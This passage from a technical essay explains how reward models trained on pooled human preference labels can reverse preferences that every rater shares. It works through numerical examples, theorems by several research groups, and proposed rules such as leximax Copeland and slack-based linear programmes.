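Other developers drop the labels that disagree most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings for each pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of over 40,000 pairs, and kept the three ratings closest to one another. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

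That number is a poor measure of how much people agree. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three always match, so keeping the three closest labels would give perfect agreement. The real scale has six levels, so the effect is weaker. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.39 with the contested pairs included. Wang and colleagues give 0.88 for a related set of preference labels that had been filtered in a similar way, although the two sets used different rating scales.

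*BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, keeps only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. The excluded cases include formatting styles that some people find readable and others find unsuitable for formal writing. This filter is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but in training data it would remove the comparisons that show how raters' interests conflict.

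If only unanimous pairs remain, every weighted sum with positive weights fits the labels, and so does a reward that matches Ada's preferences and gives Ben's no weight. For example, without the necklace pair they disagree on, the data show only that both prefer either answer to a refusal. The reward model must still score the long and short answers, and which one scores higher will depend on what it learned about length from other prompts.

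## Whether trained reward models respect the agreement there is

If a developer could set each response's reward independently, training on pooled labels would never reverse a unanimous preference, because it would rank responses by Borda score. Real reward models compute every reward from shared parameters so that they can score responses no rater has seen. Fitting one comparison therefore changes the rewards of other responses too, so a trained reward model can rank a response below one that every rater likes less, which violates even Pareto over responses.

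Ge and colleagues study this problem in a setting they call linear social choice. Each response y has a known feature vector φ(y), and rater i ranks responses by ⟨θᵢ, φ(y)⟩, where θᵢ is a hidden parameter vector. The reward must have the same form, ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩. "Linear" means linear in the features, and the setting does not require θ to be a weighted sum of the raters' vectors.

A loss-based rule chooses the θ that minimises

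$$\sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y\succ y'}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(y')-r_\theta(y)\big),$$

where n counts the raters who prefer y to y′, and ℓ is a penalty that usually grows as the reward favours y′. With ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ), this is Bradley–Terry training.

### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Suppose four raters compare every pair among four answers to a question. For three of them, an answer's utility is its length in hundreds of words plus a tenth of its accuracy score. The fourth cares only about brevity, so this rater's utility is minus the length.

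| Answer | Length (hundreds of words) | Accuracy (out of 100) | Utility for three raters | Utility for the fourth | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 90 | 12 | −3 | 1.36 |
| Medium | 2 | 90 | 11 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Short | 1 | 40 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Short, corrected | 0.95 | 41 | 5.05 | −0.95 | −0.02 |

The corrected answer is the short answer with five words cut and a small error fixed. All four raters prefer it to the original, and this is the only pair they agree on. Yet Bradley–Terry training gives it the lower reward. The best fit adds 0.486 for every hundred words and 0.0078 for every point of accuracy, so cutting five words lowers the reward by 0.024, while fixing the error raises it by only 0.008.

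The other five pairs each split the raters three to one. For such a pair, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.1, and it rises if the gap is larger or smaller. Training adjusts only two numbers, one for length and one for accuracy, and these five pairs largely determine both. For example, the long and medium answers differ only in length, so the model can fit that pair only by rewarding length.

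The unanimous pair has little influence because its two answers are so similar. Raising the reward gap between them to zero would reduce the loss on each rater's label only from 0.701 to 0.693. But with the reward for length unchanged, the reward for accuracy would have to more than triple, which would make the model fit the other five pairs worse.

The reversed gap is tiny, but the same parameters also score answers outside the training data. They give a 300-word answer with an accuracy of 50 a reward 0.66 higher than a 100-word answer with an accuracy of 90, although all four raters would prefer the shorter answer. If the base model produces the two equally often, a policy trained with β = 5 produces the longer answer 27 times as often as the shorter one.

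### The general result

Ge and colleagues prove that, for every loss in a broad class, there are responses and raters for which the trained reward reverses a unanimous preference. The loss must be lower at some reward gap than at a tie, and it must be either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. Collecting more labels doesn't prevent the reversal, because the proof already assumes the developer has every rater's complete ranking. The theorem doesn't show how common such datasets are.

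The proof starts with three responses whose best-fitting reward depends mainly on one feature, then adds a near-copy of each. One near-copy is slightly lower on that feature and higher on another by an even smaller amount, so that every rater prefers it to the original but its reward is no higher.

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues reported that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but that the theorem holds once it is corrected. The incorrect value is the vector (1, 1), which is supposed to produce the majority's ranking. The near-copy differs from its original by −ε on the first feature and δε on the second, with δ below 1, so (1, 1) ranks the copy below the original when it should rank it above. The vector (1, 2/δ) ranks the copy above the original and also produces the rest of the majority's ranking.

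### Why a weighted sum cannot fail this way

If a developer knew the raters' own vectors and added them with non-negative weights, the reward could never reverse a unanimous preference. For any two responses,

$$\Big\langle \sum_i w_i\theta_i,\; \varphi(y)-\varphi(y')\Big\rangle=\sum_i w_i\,\big\langle\theta_i,\;\varphi(y)-\varphi(y')\big\rangle.$$

If every rater prefers y, every inner product on the right is positive, so the total is positive unless all the weights are zero. In the example, the four raters' utilities add up to 0.2 more for the corrected answer.

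The trained reward in the example is also a combination of the raters' utilities, but the fourth rater's weight is negative. Up to a constant, the reward equals 0.08 times the utility shared by the other three raters minus 0.41 times the fourth rater's utility. It therefore falls when the fourth rater's utility rises and the other three raters' utility stays the same.

There is also a converse. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the unanimity condition from the responses in the data to every direction in feature space. If every rater approves of a change in the features, the reward must rise with that change. If at least one change is better for everyone, Farkas's lemma implies that θ meets this condition exactly when it is a weighted sum of the raters' vectors, with non-negative weights that aren't all zero. This is essentially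 Harsanyi's theorem again, since moving from one lottery over responses to another changes the expected features in some direction.

Pooled training doesn't compute this sum because it sees only the raters' votes on each feature difference z, not their vectors. With Bradley–Terry loss, the best θ satisfies

$$\sum_z \sigma(\langle\theta,z\rangle)\,z=\sum_z P(z)\,z,$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and P(z) is the share of raters who approve of z. Training therefore matches the predicted votes to the actual ones, after multiplying each by the difference in features. The result depends on which features happen to vary together. The three raters care a lot about accuracy, but they picked the longer answer in all five disputed pairs, so their votes look like votes for length.

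The distortion disappears for some distributions of comparisons, including the normally distributed feature differences in Aouad and colleagues' analysis.

A developer who knows which rater gave each label can instead fit a separate reward for each rater and add them. If each rater's ranking is linear in the features, some vector reproduces all of that rater's labels, and the sum of these vectors respects every unanimous pair in the data. This requires enough labels from each rater, and the developer still has to choose how to scale the rewards before adding them.

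### More flexible rewards and better-balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that using a more flexible reward doesn't remove the failure. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, they construct a dataset with two features, three raters and k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which training reverses a unanimous preference. That is four responses for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten.

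Two of the raters want more of the first feature, and the third wants more of the second. The proof begins with two responses that have identical features and finds the rewards that training would produce if each could be set freely. It then places the other responses so that the negative of the sum of the two features is the only polynomial of the allowed degree that gives exactly those rewards. Finally, it moves one of the two identical responses slightly up on both features. All three raters prefer the moved response, but the trained reward stays close to the negative of the sum and so ranks the moved response below the other.

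For every degree, there is a dataset on which the fitted polynomial fails to respect unanimity. But for any fixed dataset, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any reward to each response, and the fit then respects unanimity among the responses in that dataset. It still offers no guarantee for responses outside the dataset, which a reward model is built to score.

A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters stay within a suitable finite bound. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to fixed-size transformers, the kind of network used in modern language models.

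A reward model with limited capacity can reverse a rater's preference even when there is only one rater. If the parameter vector must have a fixed length, training uses that length for the comparisons that reduce the loss most. Feature differences that are large or point in a common direction count for more, so the model can rank two similar responses in the wrong order. With several raters, disagreement has much the same effect as a limit on length, because the loss on disputed pairs penalises large reward gaps.

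Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Suppose comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally often, all feature differences have the same length, and every rater labels every comparison. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward then respects unanimity in every direction, including ones outside the data, for a broad class of convex losses. (At least two raters must have different directions.)

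The proof relies on symmetry. With balanced data, each rater's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that rater's vector. If θ goes against a change that everyone approves of, some rotation of θ brings it closer to every rater's vector and lowers every rater's loss, so the original θ can't have been the best fit. By the converse above, balanced training gives a weighted sum whenever some change benefits everyone.

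Training can reverse a unanimous preference even when the directions of the differences are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with an example that has two nearly opposed groups of raters and differences that are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can fix unequal lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Uneven directions are harder to fix, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

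What counts as balanced also depends on the units of the features. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words stretches the feature space and changes which directions look common. This doesn't affect an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, but it does affect a fit to rescaled differences. The embeddings that language models produce have no obviously correct units, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether there is a meaningful reference for balancing them.

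### Building unanimity into the rule

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that enforces unanimity directly, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats in a majority vote. The rule gives first place to the highest-scoring response among those that some linear reward can rank first without reversing any unanimous pair. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continues down the ranking. Each check is a linear programme, so the rule runs in polynomial time.

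The explicit check for unanimity is necessary. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences when rewards are linear in features.

The example has nine responses, four features and five raters. Eight responses score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, while the ninth scores 0.2 on all four. A majority prefers the ninth to each of the others, but no linear reward can rank it first, because one of the other eight always scores higher. Whichever response the rule ranks above the ninth, the same majorities could come from rankings in which all five raters prefer the ninth to that response. The rule uses only the majorities, so it can't rule out those rankings.

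Leximax Copeland avoids this by treating unanimous pairs separately. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majority's choices form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the rule returns that ranking. In the four-answer example, the rule returns the three raters' ranking. The corrected answer now ranks above the original, but the fourth rater's preferences don't affect the result.

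The rule assumes that each rater's ranking is linear in the features, so any single rater's linear reward respects all the unanimous pairs. If raters care about something the features leave out, there may be no linear reward that does. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that in that case the rule can't fill even the first place. A developer can't test the assumption without collecting complete rankings.

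Another limitation is that the rule determines only an order. Many parameter vectors produce the same order with different gaps between rewards, and some may still go against the raters' shared preferences about lotteries.

### Allowing exceptions to linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about raters' rankings and measure how far a reward must depart from linearity to respect their agreement. They give each response a correction, called slack:

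$$r(y)=\langle\theta,\varphi(y)\rangle+\varepsilon_y.$$

A linear programme then finds the smallest total slack for which the preferred response leads by at least a margin η on every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops some majority pairs to break them, but it keeps every unanimous pair. Each entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise scaling θ up could make the required slack arbitrarily small.

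A solution always exists, because even with θ at zero, the developer can use slack alone to space the responses η apart in the required order. For m responses, this needs a total slack of at most about ηm²/4, and some datasets need at least half that much. Halving the margin η at least halves the smallest total slack, so a small amount of slack doesn't show that the linear part is nearly right.

The linear part matters most because a new response has no slack term, yet minimising slack can make the linear part worse. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one rater and four responses whose single feature takes the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The solution with the least slack has a negative θ, which without the slack terms puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order. A positive θ puts only two in the wrong order but needs more slack.

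They therefore add a penalty, multiplied by a parameter λ, for every pair on which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. With λ at 30, the programme switches to the positive θ, and total slack rises from 3.0 to 4.95. Raising λ generally makes the linear part more accurate and the slack larger, but total slack never exceeds about (η + Δ√d)m²/4, where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two compared responses and d is the number of features.

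Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear part on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers built to help groups find common ground. Groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. Each trial used 500 groups, and so 2,000 statements. A fixed language model turned each question and statement into 768 features. The table gives the share of pairs that each linear reward put in the wrong order.

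| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |

The penalised method's error rate was 16.12 percentage points lower than Bradley–Terry's, a reduction of about 92%. Most of the reduction came from pairs on which the group disagreed. Bradley–Terry reversed only about one unanimous pair in 45, and the raters may have agreed on some of those by chance. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, five people chosen at random will all agree 9% of the time.

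The penalised method's advantage on unanimous pairs also wasn't consistent. Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs in five of eight further tests with fewer features, including all four with 500 groups. This may be because a unanimous pair gives Bradley–Terry five votes on one side, whereas the penalty is the same for a 5–0 vote as for a 3–2 vote. A developer who cares mainly about unanimity could give unanimous pairs a larger penalty.

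All these errors are on the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how well either method predicts agreement about new statements. The Bradley–Terry baseline may also do better with more iterations, since its optimiser stopped after at most 100.

### When standard training follows the labels

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why training on human feedback works well in practice if it violates so many conditions from social choice theory. They point out that each comparison usually has only one label, and show that standard training then respects majorities under mild assumptions. A response that beats every other gets the highest reward, and if the winners of all the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the reward reproduces it.

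In the simplest case, every pair of responses has exactly one label. A response's Borda score is then the share of its comparisons that it wins, so a response that wins them all ranks first. If several people label each pair, replacing their labels with the majority's choice before training gives the same guarantee, because training then follows Copeland's rule.

With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. If 60% of raters prefer y to y′, there is a 40% chance that the one label favours y′, and the guarantee then applies to the response that only a minority prefers. Every labelled pair also looks unanimous, whether or not other raters would agree. The result therefore shows that training can follow the labels it gets, but not that it follows what the raters agree on.

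Xiao and colleagues also let the reward take any value for each response. Their guarantees don't extend to rewards that are linear in features, where a rule based on majority choices can reverse unanimous preferences.

### Large neural reward models

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers train the features as well as θ. A large model can then learn to separate responses whose features were almost identical before training, so it can more easily fit a unanimous pair without worsening its fit to other pairs. This makes reversals in the training data less likely, but doesn't rule them out.

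The risk is harder to judge for new responses. If length and accuracy usually rise together in the training data, a large model can learn to reward length too, and may then score a long, inaccurate answer above a short, accurate one. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for such imbalances by finding the directions along which the embeddings of compared responses differ most. This could help identify comparisons worth collecting, such as those between short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones.

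Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles instead of many people. Large groups are rarely unanimous, but one response can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. If a developer pools comparisons made under these principles, the reward could be higher for a response that is worse by all of them. Scoring responses on each principle separately and adding the scores with positive weights would avoid this, as long as the separate scores are right.

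The evidence so far doesn't show how often large reward models reverse unanimous preferences. The results from Ge and colleagues and from Hollender and Kraiczy are theoretical, and Nasipuri and colleagues tested only linear rewards on fixed embeddings. A developer could test this directly with a dataset that keeps each rater's label, such as MultiPref or HelpSteer2. They could set aside the pairs on which all raters agreed, train on the rest, and count how often the reward model prefers the response that every rater rejected. Asking new raters about the reversed pairs would help separate real failures from cases where a few people happened to agree.
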